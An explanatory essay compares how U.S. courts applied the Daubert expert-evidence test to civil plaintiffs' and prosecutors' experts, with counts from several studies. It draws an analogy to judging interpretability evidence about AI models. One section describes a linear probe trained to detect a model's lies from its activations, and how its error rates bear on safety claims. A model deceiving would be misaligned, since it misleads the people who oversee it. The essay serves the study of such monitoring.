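# Uneven Use of the Daubert Test in Civil and Criminal Cases, and What It Suggests for Judging AI Interpretability Evidence

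## What does the Daubert test require, and how does it bear on AI?

The Daubert test is the reliability check that U.S. federal judges apply to expert evidence before a jury may hear it. It is named after the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, and its current wording is in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The rule is the same for civil and criminal trials, but several legal scholars, including Risinger (2000) in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, have found that judges apply it far more strictly to injured plaintiffs' experts than to prosecutors'.

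A similar problem may arise outside the courts. Companies that build AI models, and outsiders who dispute their claims, can now argue from measurements of what happens inside a model. Whoever decides whether those measurements are reliable enough to act on could hold one side to a stricter standard than the other, as judges have.

### Why judges screen experts

Most witnesses tell the jury what they saw or heard, but an expert witness gives an opinion based on specialised knowledge, such as that a drug can cause a certain birth defect or that two samples of handwriting came from the same person. Each party picks its own experts. *Trials & tribulations* (Haack, 2003), a philosopher's account of science in American courts, traces complaints about this arrangement to 1858, when the Supreme Court remarked that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". It also reports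 an estimate that experts testified in around 70 percent of American cases by 1990.

An expert's testimony can decide a case. As Risinger points out, the rules let experts phrase their opinions in terms of the issue the jury has to decide, so a jury that believes the expert needs nothing more on that issue. According to the official notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), judges must check expert testimony because jurors may lack the knowledge to evaluate an expert's methods, or to notice when the expert's conclusions go further than the methods allow.

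The alternative is to admit nearly everything and trust cross-examination to expose the weak testimony. The Supreme Court came close to that view in *Barefoot* (1983), a Texas criminal case in which the jury heard psychiatrists predict that the defendant would be dangerous in future. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that two out of three such predictions are wrong. The majority still thought a jury could hear them and decide how much weight to give them. Justice Blackmun, who wrote the majority opinion in *Daubert* ten years later, dissented because he doubted that the adversary process would "cut through the facade of superior knowledge".

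### What the Supreme Court asked for

The older standard came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded an early lie-detector test because the method had not gained "general acceptance" in its field. A judge who followed *Frye* could rely largely on how many scientists in the field accepted a method. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975, did not mention general acceptance, and lawyers argued for years over whether the *Frye* standard still applied.

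*Daubert* settled the argument. The plaintiffs said that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug, had caused birth defects in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, on the drug's chemical structure and on a fresh analysis of existing studies of human populations. The trial judge found that scientists did not generally accept these methods as proof of causation, excluded the experts and ruled for the company without a trial. According to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of a reference manual for judges, the Supreme Court was unanimous in rejecting general acceptance as the only test. The majority made the judge a "gatekeeper", who must find it more likely than not that the expert's methods are reliable and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. It offered five factors to help:

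- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or already has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist that control how people use it;
- how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

Some accounts, including Haack's, list four factors and leave out standards. No single factor is decisive, and a judge may admit a sound new theory that nobody has yet published.

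A 2021 criminal case, *United States v. Gissantaner*, illustrates how a court applies the five factors. Prosecutors charged a man with having a gun when his criminal record barred him from it, and the gun's handle carried DNA from several people. A program called STRmix produced a likelihood ratio of 49 million to 1, meaning that the DNA mixture was 49 million times more probable if the defendant had contributed to it than if he had not. The trial judge excluded this evidence, and the appeals court reversed him. According to the National Academies account, the appeals court noted that laboratories had tested STRmix on mixtures from known contributors, that more than 50 peer-reviewed articles had featured it, and that it had correctly ruled out non-contributors 99.1 percent of the time. Forensic laboratories had national standards for such software, and the FBI used the program. All five factors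 favored admitting the evidence, whereas most disputes about experts are less clear-cut.

When the Bendectin plaintiffs' case went back to the lower court, the judges excluded their experts again, this time under the new test. The experts had prepared their research solely for the lawsuit, no journal had reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The judges complained that they had received only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and "assurances of reliability". Although the old standard had been rejected as too rigid, Haack thinks the new requirements were arguably more demanding.

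Two later decisions completed the test. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) allowed a judge to exclude an expert when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide, and held that appeals courts may overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert, scientific or not, and let the judge use whichever of the five factors suit the testimony.

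This leaves a great deal to the individual judge. Chief Justice Rehnquist complained in *Daubert* that the majority was turning judges into "amateur scientists". Haack objects to the majority's use of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if evidence could show it to be false. Popper also held that passing tests does not show a theory to be true or even probable, so a judge cannot use his philosophy to decide which testimony to rely on. Haack doubts that any wording could settle that question. She writes that by the time of *Kumho Tire*, the Court had stopped looking for such wording and had given judges wide discretion with little guidance. Two judges can therefore treat similar experts quite differently while both stay within the law.

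### What Rule 702 says now

Under the present text, in force since December 2023, a witness whose knowledge, skill, experience, training or education makes them an expert may give an opinion if the proponent, the party offering the evidence, shows the court that it is "more likely than not" that:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact" (normally the jury) to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact;
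- (b) the testimony "is based on sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods"; and
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case.

The rule puts the burden of showing reliability on the proponent, the party offering the expert. The other party does not have to prove the expert unreliable, but it must raise an objection, called a challenge. The rule does not require a judge to make a finding about an expert nobody disputes, so an unchallenged expert can reach the jury without a ruling on reliability.

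The test is also easier to pass than it may sound. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, a proponent must show only that the expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. Two experts who contradict each other can both pass, and the jury then chooses between them. Judges exclude experts only in exceptional cases, according to the notes from 2000. The 2023 wording states the proponent's burden explicitly because many courts had been leaving questions about an expert's data and reasoning to the jury.

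### Who calls the experts, and who has to prove what

In the civil cases that matter most here, an injured person sues a company. The plaintiff has to prove that the company's product caused the harm, which a lay witness can rarely do. A woman can testify that she took a drug and that her child was born with a shortened arm, but she cannot testify from experience that the drug caused the defect. If the judge excludes her expert on causation, she often cannot prove her case, and the judge may rule for the company before trial, as happened in *Daubert* and *Joiner*.

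Prosecutors have to prove guilt, and they offer experts for much the same reason, such as fingerprint examiners, ballistics examiners and chemists who identify drugs. Risinger observes that the lax admission of experts in the 1970s and early 1980s helped whichever party carried the burden of proof, which generally meant civil plaintiffs and prosecutors. Their opponents call experts too. A company will have its own toxicologist, and an accused person may call a psychologist to explain how eyewitnesses make mistakes. All four kinds of party have to satisfy the same Rule 702 when they are the proponent of an expert.

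A civil plaintiff normally wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Risinger ties this difference to the view in law that a wrongful conviction is substantially worse than a mistaken civil judgment. An error in a criminal case can put an innocent person in prison rather than just cost a company money. From this alone, one would expect judges to be at least as careful with a prosecutor's expert as with a plaintiff's, and probably more so.

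Judges should screen experts at least as strictly in criminal cases as in civil ones, even though the accused is also protected by a higher standard of proof. That standard applies to the whole case, so a jury can hear a doubtful examiner and still acquit. Under Rule 702, judges apply the same more-likely-than-not test to each expert in either court, and the rule does not require extra strictness in criminal cases. But judges screen experts because jurors may be unable to tell a good method from a bad one, and jurors who wrongly believe that an examiner cannot be mistaken will have no reasonable doubt to act on. Seaman (2013), in *A Tale of Two Dauberts*, sees the appeal of a rule under which reliability means the same thing "whether the trial concerns a slip-and-fall, a business dispute, or a murder".

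### Evidence from inside an AI model

Most evidence about an AI model comes from asking it questions and grading its answers. Interpretability evidence comes from inside the model, either from its activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer, or from the components that compute them.

A probe is a simple example. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from the activations. Suppose the property is deception. The researchers collect a thousand answers that they know to be honest and a thousand that they obtained by instructing the model to lie. For each answer they record the activations at one stage of the computation, which might give them a list of 4,000 numbers, h₁ to h₄₀₀₀. Training then finds a weight for each place in the list, so that the sum

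w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₀₀h₄₀₀₀

tends to come out high for the lies and low for the honest answers. The researchers pick a cut-off and run the probe on answers that played no part in the training. A sum above the cut-off counts as a sign of deception. The probe can go wrong by flagging an honest answer, which is a false alarm, or by passing over a lie, which is a miss.

Now suppose the developer, the company that built the model and controls access to its internals, runs this probe on 10,000 test conversations and gets no flags. It may cite that result to support a safety claim, meaning a claim that the model lacks a dangerous property or is safe enough to train further or release. A critic, such as an outside researcher, campaigner, litigant or official who disputes the developer's account, might run the probe on other conversations and find that it flags forty of them. The critic may then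 cite those flags to support a risk claim, meaning a claim that the model has the dangerous property or is not safe enough for either step.

Both parties rely on the same probe. The developer's 10,000 conversations without a flag mean little if the probe misses most lies, and the critic's forty flags mean little if it often raises false alarms. Before accepting either claim, the decision-maker, whether a judge, a regulator, an auditor or a committee inside the company, needs to know how often the probe makes each kind of error.

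No law requires developers to put any of this through the Daubert test. Developers usually report their results in a system card, a document they publish with a model to describe its tests and risks. Rule 702 does not apply to system cards because it governs expert testimony in federal court. If someone sued a developer and called an expert to explain a probe, the other side could challenge that expert under Rule 702.

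The closest thing to an extension is a proposed Rule 707. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the draft would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. It would cover an AI system's output when a party uses it in court much as it would use an expert's opinion, but not what a developer publishes about its own model. The draft is not law. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee in charge sent it back for revision and further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that it was more than three years from taking effect, at the earliest.

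The comparison between the courts and AI is therefore an argument by analogy. It concerns the people who apply a standard more than the evidence they apply it to, so it doesn't require a probe to resemble a fingerprint. Seaman concludes from the federal courts' experience that "even a seemingly unitary standard will, in practice, be disparately applied". If this happened because people with wide discretion were more lenient towards parties they trusted or methods they had long accepted, a shared standard for interpretability evidence could also be applied unevenly, in favour of developers or their critics. The analogy is much weaker if the cause was peculiar to courts, such as the quality of the lawyers on each side or the kinds of expertise each side needs.

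## How differently did courts treat plaintiffs' and prosecutors' experts?

Risinger, a law professor, counted federal trial judges' rulings on challenged experts in the six years after *Daubert*. The judges rejected nearly two-thirds of the civil plaintiffs' experts whose reliability defendants challenged. They also published twelve opinions citing *Daubert* on challenges to a prosecutor's expert, and they did not completely exclude the expert in any of them.

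### How Risinger counted the rulings

Risinger searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for every opinion that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and 2 August 1999. He found 1,593, of which 416 came from federal appeals courts, 649 from federal trial courts and 528 from state courts. *Daubert* does not bind state courts, and some that cited it still applied *Frye* or their own test.

Risinger read all the criminal opinions himself. A research assistant he had trained read half of the civil ones: the earliest sixth, the middle sixth and the latest sixth by date. Risinger describes this half as randomly selected, but it is a sample of three periods. In the criminal cases he kept only disputes about evidence of guilt or innocence, which excluded rulings on matters such as sentencing.

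The civil results are rounded proportions, and Risinger warns that he cared more about rough size than exact counts. For example, he reports 54 complaints by criminal defendants about excluded experts in his main text and 55 in his afterword.

He also compared how often judges wrote about expert reliability before and after *Daubert*. No opinion could cite *Daubert* before 1993, so he used citations of *Frye* as a stand-in for the earlier period. In the six years before *Daubert*, 12 criminal and 17 civil opinions from federal trial courts cited *Frye*. In the six years after it, 65 criminal and 584 civil opinions cited *Daubert*, a fivefold rise in criminal cases and a thirty-four-fold rise in civil ones.

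### What he found

The table shows how often challenges to experts succeeded. In the appeals courts, a challenge counts as successful if the court found fault with a trial judge's decision to admit an expert or upheld a decision to exclude one.

| Court | Who offered the expert | Challenges counted | Rulings against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals | Prosecutor | 67 | 6 (9%) |
| Federal appeals | Criminal defendant | 54 | 44 (81%) |
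| Federal appeals | Civil plaintiff | nearly 90% of the civil sample | nearly two-thirds |
| Federal appeals | Civil defendant | a small number | slightly more than half |
| Federal trial | Prosecutor | 12 | 1 restricted, none excluded |
| Federal trial | Criminal defendant | 42 | 28 (67%) |
| Federal trial | Civil plaintiff | most of the civil sample | nearly two-thirds |
| Federal trial | Civil defendant | a small number | less than half |
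| State | Prosecutor | 211 | 50 (24%) |
| State | Criminal defendant | 70 | about three-quarters |
| State | Civil plaintiff | 82% of the civil sample | 40% |
| State | Civil defendant | a small number | about 40% |

Prosecutors' experts were less vulnerable than the six federal appeals that went against prosecutors suggest. Only one of the six produced a reversal because the evidence itself was unreliable. In that case, a vehicular homicide, the trial judge had admitted a portable breath test without checking its validity, and the appeals court ordered a new trial. In another case, the trial judge had held no reliability hearing on a test for cocaine residue, so the appeals court sent the case back for one.

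In three more cases, experts testified beyond their expertise, such as an arson investigator who told the jury that a fire was "arson for profit". The appeals courts found the error harmless in each case, meaning it did not affect the verdict, and let the convictions stand. In the sixth case, the government itself appealed before trial. It wanted an agent to estimate the ages of people in photographs, but the judge had limited the government to copies that were too fuzzy for the method, and the appeals court agreed with the judge.

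Criminal defendants won ten of their 54 complaints about excluded experts, but in seven of those the appeals court only ordered the trial judge to hold a hearing, after which the judge could exclude the expert again. Only one defendant got a new trial because the judge had wrongly excluded an expert. That expert was Mark Denbeaux, a critic of handwriting identification and Risinger's frequent co-author. Risinger was therefore taking part in the dispute over forensic evidence while studying it, though he published his search terms so that others could repeat the count.

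Federal trial judges excluded two-thirds of the challenged experts called by criminal defendants, about the same share as for civil plaintiffs, so the table does not mean that judges were simply lax in criminal cases. Prosecutors' experts fared far better than everyone else's.

Risinger reports in his abstract that civil defendants' experts usually survived challenges. That is true of his trial-court sample, but in his appeals sample plaintiffs won slightly more than half of the disputes over these experts. He had few such cases in either sample, so his evidence that judges favoured civil defendants' experts over plaintiffs' is much weaker than his evidence about prosecutors.

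The gap was also narrower in state courts, where prosecutors lost 24 percent of the challenges to their experts and civil plaintiffs lost 40 percent. In 17 of the prosecutors' 50 losses, the court ruled on the circumstances of the case and did not decide whether the expertise could be reliable in general. Risinger attributes the higher loss rate partly to three subjects that came up more often in state courts: DNA, a roadside eye test for drunkenness, and "syndrome" evidence, such as testimony that a child's behaviour fits a pattern seen in victims of sexual abuse. When prosecutors offered syndrome evidence, the government won 16 cases, the defence won 12, and one had a mixed result.

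Before publication, Risinger added another year of opinions, up to August 2000. Federal appeals courts sided with prosecutors in 17 of 20 challenges to their experts and rejected 14 of 15 complaints from defendants whose own experts had been excluded. Federal trial judges fully admitted five of six challenged prosecution experts and restricted the sixth. In civil cases, they upheld two-thirds of the challenges to plaintiffs' experts, and three-quarters in tort cases, where someone sues over an injury or other wrong.

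The gap widened in state courts that year. Challenges to prosecutors' experts succeeded 6 times out of 50, or 12 percent, while the success rate against civil plaintiffs' experts rose to 50 percent. State courts reversed two convictions over a prosecution expert, and one of those convictions rested partly on an earprint match.

### What other researchers counted

Groscup, Penrod, Studebaker and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, searched for criminal appeals about the admission of expert witnesses, from five and a half years before *Daubert* to five and a half years after it, whether or not the court cited the decision. They took all the federal cases that met their criteria and a random selection of the state ones. Graduate students trained in law and psychology then coded each of the 693 experts in these appeals on more than 100 variables.

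In these appealed cases, trial judges admitted 95.8 percent of the prosecution's experts and 7.8 percent of the defence's. After the appeals courts ruled, the figures were 85.1 percent and 18.8 percent.

These numbers look more lopsided than Risinger's, but the trial-level figures mostly reflect who appeals. A convicted defendant has no reason to appeal a ruling that let a defence expert testify, so nearly every defence expert in the sample is one whom a judge had excluded. The appeals courts themselves were almost even-handed, lowering the admission rate for prosecution experts by about 11 percentage points and raising the rate for defence experts by about the same amount.

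Comparing admission rates before and after *Daubert* is more informative. If the decision had made judges stricter with criminal evidence, they should have admitted a smaller share of experts. In the appealed cases, trial judges admitted 75.4 percent of experts before *Daubert* and 72.2 percent after it, while the appeals courts' rate rose from 67.8 to 71.7 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

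The main civil study from the period is RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), by Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill. *Kumho Tire and Expert Reliability* (Denbeaux and Risinger, 2003) describes its method. A search with 27 terms returned 4,097 federal trial-court opinions from 1980 to mid-1999. Law students and recent graduates read a random third of them and identified 399 challenges to an expert's reliability, 163 of them from before *Daubert*.

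Dixon and Gill found that after *Daubert* more injured plaintiffs lost their cases before trial because a judge had excluded their expert evidence. In half of those cases, the excluded evidence concerned the cause of the injury. Their study covers no criminal cases, so it cannot measure the gap by itself. But together with the flat rates that Groscup and colleagues found, it suggests that civil and criminal courts diverged because judges became stricter with civil plaintiffs and treated prosecutors much as before.

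*Daubert* may explain only part of that change. When Denbeaux and Risinger reread the 163 earlier rulings, they found that serious disputes about reliability had begun to multiply around 1985. Most of these disputes concerned whether exposure to a chemical or drug had raised a plaintiff's risk of disease, and judges had excluded the expert in two-thirds of those 24 cases before *Daubert*. Denbeaux and Risinger also disagreed with some of RAND's coding. Nearly a third of the exclusions before *Daubert* involved witnesses who wanted to give what amounted to legal opinions, which judges have long refused to admit whether or not they are reliable.

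Scholars still dispute how much the choice of test matters. *The Myth of the Reliability Test* (Garrett and Fabricant, 2018) cites one study that found no practical difference between states that used *Frye* and those that used *Daubert*. It cites another that found companies and other civil litigants acting as if *Daubert* were stricter, judging by how often cases moved from state to federal court.

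In *The (near) irrelevance of Daubert to criminal justice*, the lawyer Peter Neufeld (2005) argues that nearly every criminal trial includes expert testimony, yet defence lawyers rarely use *Daubert* to challenge it. Garrett and Fabricant report his figures for the first seven years after *Daubert*: 211 reported challenges to prosecution experts, and 67 federal appeals, of which the government won all but six. These totals match Risinger's for state courts and federal appeals, so they appear to cover the same cases and should not count as independent confirmation.

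Garrett and Fabricant made a new count of state criminal rulings. By then, many states had copied the reliability requirements added to Rule 702 in 2000. They found more than 850 opinions that quoted or cited those requirements, but only 229 that discussed them even minimally. Just 30 of the 229 considered whether the expert had applied the method reliably. About 40 relied mainly on the fact that earlier courts had admitted the same kind of evidence.

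In 16 of the 229 rulings, the court decided that a prosecution expert should not have testified, and in 34 it upheld the exclusion of a defence expert. The pattern was similar in the 53 rulings on psychological testimony, which ranged from child-abuse evidence to false confessions. Courts in that group excluded defence experts in six of eleven cases and a prosecution expert in only one case. Garrett and Fabricant write that prosecutors may rarely have their experts excluded, but "we cannot say so based on the observed appellate opinions".

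Garrett and Fabricant's count is the most recent of these, and it ends in 2017, so we can't tell from these studies whether the gap has persisted under the 2023 wording of Rule 702. Garrett and Fabricant give a reason to doubt that new wording alone would close it. The rule already required reliability when they made their count, and they blame judges for not applying that requirement. Testing that prediction would require a count of rulings made since 2023.

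### How published rulings can mislead

Most of these figures come from appeals, which are an unrepresentative sample of trial judges' rulings. If a judge excludes a prosecution expert, the government cannot appeal an acquittal, and a convicted defendant has no reason to challenge the exclusion. The government can sometimes appeal an exclusion before trial, as it did over the fuzzy photographs, but that was the only such appeal among Risinger's 67 cases.

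This selection effect could be large. Suppose defendants challenge 100 prosecution experts and trial judges exclude 40. The other 60 testify, and 50 of the defendants they testify against are convicted and appeal. If the appeals courts find an error in five of those cases, prosecutors will have lost 10 percent of the published appeals, even though trial judges excluded 40 percent of the challenged experts.

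In civil cases, by contrast, a plaintiff whose case fails for lack of an expert can appeal, so the exclusion can show up in appeals court decisions. Appeals courts also defer to trial judges on expert testimony, so they uphold most rulings, whether the judge admitted or excluded the expert. For both reasons, the gap between 9 percent and nearly two-thirds in the federal appeals courts probably exaggerates the difference in how trial judges behaved.

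Trial-court opinions avoid this problem, and the gap is just as wide there. Risinger had only twelve challenges to prosecution experts to study. But if judges had ruled against prosecutors' experts two-thirds of the time, as they did with plaintiffs' experts, the chance of seeing no more than one adverse ruling in twelve would be about 1 in 21,000. That calculation treats the twelve as a random draw from all such challenges. On the same assumption, the true rate of adverse rulings could still be as high as about one in three, which is well below two-thirds.

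The twelve were not a random sample, because judges do not write an opinion for every ruling. Risinger thinks a judge who completely excluded a prosecution expert would nearly always have written one, at least the first time it happened with a given kind of evidence. This is plausible, but he knew of a partial exception. In the Oklahoma City bombing case, the judge restricted the government's handwriting experts in an oral ruling that no law reporter published. It became known through a transcript and is missing from Risinger's count.

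Restrictions of this kind also make it hard to interpret a simple count of experts admitted and excluded. *Up to the Courts*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, finds that judges have been very reluctant to exclude established forensic methods but more willing to limit what the experts may say. The one restricted expert in Risinger's trial-court figures was a handwriting examiner. The judge let him point out similarities between documents but not say that the same person had written them. That was a substantial victory for the defendant, because the examiner's conclusion was what the prosecution most wanted the jury to hear.

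Exclusion rates cover only challenged experts, which distorts the picture in the other direction. If defence lawyers seldom object, as Neufeld maintains, judges exclude an even smaller share of all prosecution experts than the exclusion rate suggests. The trial-court opinions Risinger studied fit that account, since the government challenged defence experts 42 times and the defence challenged government experts only twelve times. The imbalance did not last, because government challenges had almost stopped by 2000. Risinger says he does not know why.

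The totals also mix very different kinds of expertise. Risinger himself raises the possibility that prosecutors always offer highly dependable experts, while civil plaintiffs and criminal defendants usually offer "garbage". The same standard, applied fairly, would then produce such a gap. Criminal appeals do involve a distinctive mix of experts. Groscup and colleagues found that more than a third of the experts in their sample testified about police procedures, such as how drug dealers operate. Trial judges had admitted about 90 percent of the technical experts, who were mostly these police witnesses, but only 60 percent of the scientific ones.

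The quality of prosecution evidence is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. The National Academies' *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) reviewed the methods that forensic laboratories use to match a sample to its source, and found that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to do this consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Judges had been admitting several of the other methods for decades. However, weak support for some forensic methods does not show that plaintiffs' evidence was any better. Only a comparison of rulings on the same kind of expertise can show whether judges were more lenient or the experts were stronger.

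## Does the gap remain when the same kind of evidence is compared?

The gap in Risinger's totals could mean only that prosecutors offered better experts than plaintiffs did. Lawyers' habits could also produce it, even if the experts were equally good and the judges made no mistakes. Suppose there are 100 prosecution experts and 100 plaintiffs' experts, with ten unreliable ones in each group. Company lawyers object to only 15 of the plaintiffs' experts, including all ten unreliable ones, while defence lawyers object to all 100 prosecution experts. If judges exclude only the unreliable experts, they exclude two-thirds of the challenged plaintiffs' experts and 10 percent of the challenged prosecution experts. That is close to the gap Risinger found in the federal appeals courts.

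Risinger himself raised this possibility in a passage that Seaman quotes. It fits poorly with Neufeld's observation that defence lawyers seldom object, but the totals cannot rule it out.

A like-for-like comparison compares civil and criminal rulings on one type of expertise, such as handwriting. This removes differences between fields, but not differences between individual experts in the same field or in how readily lawyers object to them.

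### Handwriting

Seaman looked for forensic expertise of doubtful reliability that parties regularly offer in both civil and criminal cases. She chose handwriting identification and fire investigation, and limited her comparison to federal courts so that every judge was formally applying the same standard.

A handwriting examiner compares a disputed document with samples known to come from a particular person and says whether that person wrote it. Prosecutors use examiners to link a defendant to a threatening letter or a forged signature. In civil cases, the parties may dispute whether a signature on a contract is genuine. The table gives Seaman's counts for both kinds of expertise.

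| Expertise and court | Opinions | Admitted in full | Admitted in part | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, criminal (prosecution's examiners) | 44 | 31 | 9 | 4 |
| Handwriting, civil | 11 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Fire, criminal | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire, civil | 135 | 98 | 8 | 29 |

The outcomes in the civil handwriting row add up to one fewer than the number of cases because in one case an appeals court overturned an exclusion and told the trial judge to decide again. Seaman also found one criminal case in which the defendant offered a handwriting examiner, whom the judge excluded. One case is too few to show whether judges favoured prosecutors over defendants on handwriting.

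Seaman leaves the comparison at percentages, but her counts allow a rough test of whether chance could explain the difference. The odds of exclusion were 7 to 4 in the civil opinions and 4 to 40 in the criminal ones, so the odds ratio is (7/4) ÷ (4/40) = 17.5. There were 11 exclusions among the 55 opinions. If they had fallen at random, about two would have landed among the 11 civil opinions. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that seven or more would:

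P = Σ C(11, k) × C(44, 11 − k) ÷ C(55, 11), summed from k = 7 to k = 11, ≈ 0.0004

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The test is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the expected direction. Chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 2,500 tries. These calculations are not Seaman's. The size of the gap is uncertain, since a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 3.5 to 87.

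The test also assumes 55 independent rulings drawn at random, and Seaman's opinions are neither independent nor random. Two come from one criminal case, *United States v. Prime*, and two from one civil case, *Deputy v. Lehman Brothers*. Dropping the trial-court opinion from each pair leaves 6 exclusions out of 10 against 4 out of 43, and raises the probability to about 0.0014. Judges also copy one another, and a judge who admits an examiner because ten earlier judges did so has not assessed the evidence independently.

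Seaman could count only written opinions, and a civil judge who excludes an examiner may have to write one because the ruling ends the case. In *Wolf v. Ramsey*, for example, the judge rejected one of the plaintiff's two examiners as unqualified, restricted what the other could say, and then ruled for the defendant without a trial. If judges write up such rulings more often than routine admissions, exclusions will look more common in civil cases than they are.

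Timing may also contribute to the gap. Some of the criminal opinions date from before *Kumho Tire*, when a judge could exempt handwriting comparison from the Daubert test by deciding that it was a practical skill and not a science, as a federal judge in New York did in 1995. The civil rulings that Seaman cites by name date from 2003 to 2006, after the Supreme Court had ended that exemption. But judges in criminal cases kept admitting handwriting examiners after *Kumho Tire*, so timing probably explains little of the gap.

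A more serious possibility is that civil litigants hired worse examiners. Seaman cites Risinger's view that competency tests show that examiners' skill varies widely, with some doing well at certain tasks and others doing badly. If government laboratories employ most of the good examiners, prosecutors' examiners deserved to have their testimony admitted more often.

Seaman's reading of the opinions suggests that this is only part of the explanation. In several criminal cases, the judge doubted the examiner's qualifications but allowed the testimony, reasoning that jurors could take those doubts into account. Many prosecution examiners were also attempting the hardest task in the field, identifying the writer of a short text that the writer may have tried to disguise.

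Judges also viewed the field differently in criminal and civil cases. According to Seaman, judges in criminal cases mostly described it as a long-established field that the police relied on and years of cross-examination had tested. In civil cases, they treated it as the work of "unqualified charlatans" with untested methods, whose opinions jurors did not need because they could compare the samples themselves. Seaman concedes that this is an exaggeration, but only a slight one.

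The National Academies' 2009 report on forensic science criticised the lack of data behind handwriting identification, but it had also made no visible difference to these rulings by the time Seaman wrote. In 2012 the District of Columbia's highest court rejected a challenge based on the report and held that juries could still hear handwriting evidence.

On page 894 of her article, Seaman writes of a tendency to be more lenient "in civil as compared to criminal cases". This is evidently a slip, since her own counts for handwriting evidence and the scholars she cites for the sentence all indicate more leniency in criminal cases.

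### Letting the examiner describe similarities only

In nine of the 40 criminal opinions that Seaman counts as admissions, the judge let the examiner describe similarities and differences but not name the writer. The same restriction appears in Risinger's trial-court figures. Lawyers call this compromise the Hines/McVeigh approach, after two of the cases.

Risinger doubts that barring handwriting examiners from saying who wrote a document hurts the prosecution much in practice. In a passage Seaman quotes, he points out that the examiner may still recite credentials and job titles before listing the similarities, and jurors can easily infer the forbidden conclusion. Examiners who believe they have identified the writer normally mention only similarities. If a lawyer asks about a difference, they attribute it to "individual variation", the ordinary unevenness of one person's writing. Risinger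 also expects that some judge will stop the defence from asking about error rates, such as examiners' 8 percent error rate on one task in a published test, because the examiner has not officially given an opinion.

Seaman thinks the compromise may be worse than admitting the full opinion. Jurors who know that judges screen experts may assume that whatever they hear has passed a scientific check, although the judge has checked very little. She compares this screening to "a flimsy guardrail", which encourages people to take risks they would avoid if they could see the danger.

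Judges have used the same compromise for fingerprints and cartridge cases, and *Up to the Courts* reports similar complaints from critics, who say that jurors trust experts too much when nobody gives them concrete information about error. But Seaman argues mainly from how jurors are likely to reason, not from experiments on how they respond to this kind of testimony. Jurors may well be less certain that the defendant wrote a document if no expert tells them so.

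Seaman counts the compromise as an admission in the criminal cases, but she counts *Wolf v. Ramsey* as an exclusion, even though the court placed the same restriction on one of the two examiners. She does so because the rulings caused the plaintiff's case to fail. That is sensible, but it makes civil courts look slightly stricter in her count.

A more consistent method is to count every similarities-only ruling as a loss for the party that offered the examiner. By that count, prosecutors lost in 13 of 44 opinions, and the parties offering examiners in civil cases lost in 8 of 11. The gap remains but is much smaller. The odds ratio falls from 17.5 to about 6.4, and the one-sided probability rises to about 0.01.

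Judges seemed for a while to be moving towards this compromise. By 2013, according to Seaman, it had fallen out of favour, and judges were mostly admitting prosecution examiners' full conclusions again.

### Fire investigation

Fire investigators testify about where and how a fire started, including whether someone set it deliberately. For decades, many of them relied on rules of thumb that later experiments disproved. At the trial of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas executed in 2004 for the deaths of his three children, an investigator told the jury that melted aluminium proved someone had used an accelerant, such as petrol, because an ordinary wood fire could not get hot enough to melt it. Experiments have since shown that accidental fires can burn as hot as fires started with an accelerant.

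Seaman did not find the same gap for these investigators as for handwriting, even though their method is so weak and so widely used. Judges admitted the prosecution's investigator without restriction in five of the six federal criminal opinions she reviewed. In the 135 civil cases, they admitted the investigators outright 98 times (73 percent) and excluded them completely 29 times (21 percent). In four other civil cases the judge admitted some experts and excluded others, and in another four the expert could testify but could not give an opinion on the cause. If those eight also count as exclusions, the civil exclusion rate is 27 percent.

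This comparison includes very few criminal cases. Two of the five defendants whose cases ended in admission had not properly objected at trial, so the appeals courts looked only for plain error, a standard much more forgiving of the trial judge's ruling. Seaman also found two cases in which a convicted defendant complained that a lawyer should have challenged the fire evidence. One judge concluded that the evidence would have been admitted anyway, and the other concluded that it would have been excluded. Adding these cases brings the criminal admission rate to six out of eight, or 75 percent, almost the same as the civil rate.

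But eight cases are too few to show that the two rates are the same. Even if they were a random sample, the true admission rate for prosecutors' investigators could be anywhere from about 35 to 97 percent. The set may also be incomplete, depending on how the field is defined. The UNC School of Government's *Fire/Arson Investigation*, a guide to rulings on this evidence, lists a 2011 federal appeal that Seaman did not include. In that case, the court approved an officer's testimony about a dog trained to detect accelerants.

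The civil fire cases also vary. Some closely resemble arson prosecutions, with an insurance company refusing to pay and calling an investigator to testify that the policyholder started the fire. In many others, the plaintiff blames a product, such as a heating pad or a cigarette lighter, and the expert may be closer to an electrical engineer than to an arson investigator. Seaman left out cases where fire expertise was marginal, but she had to judge for herself which those were.

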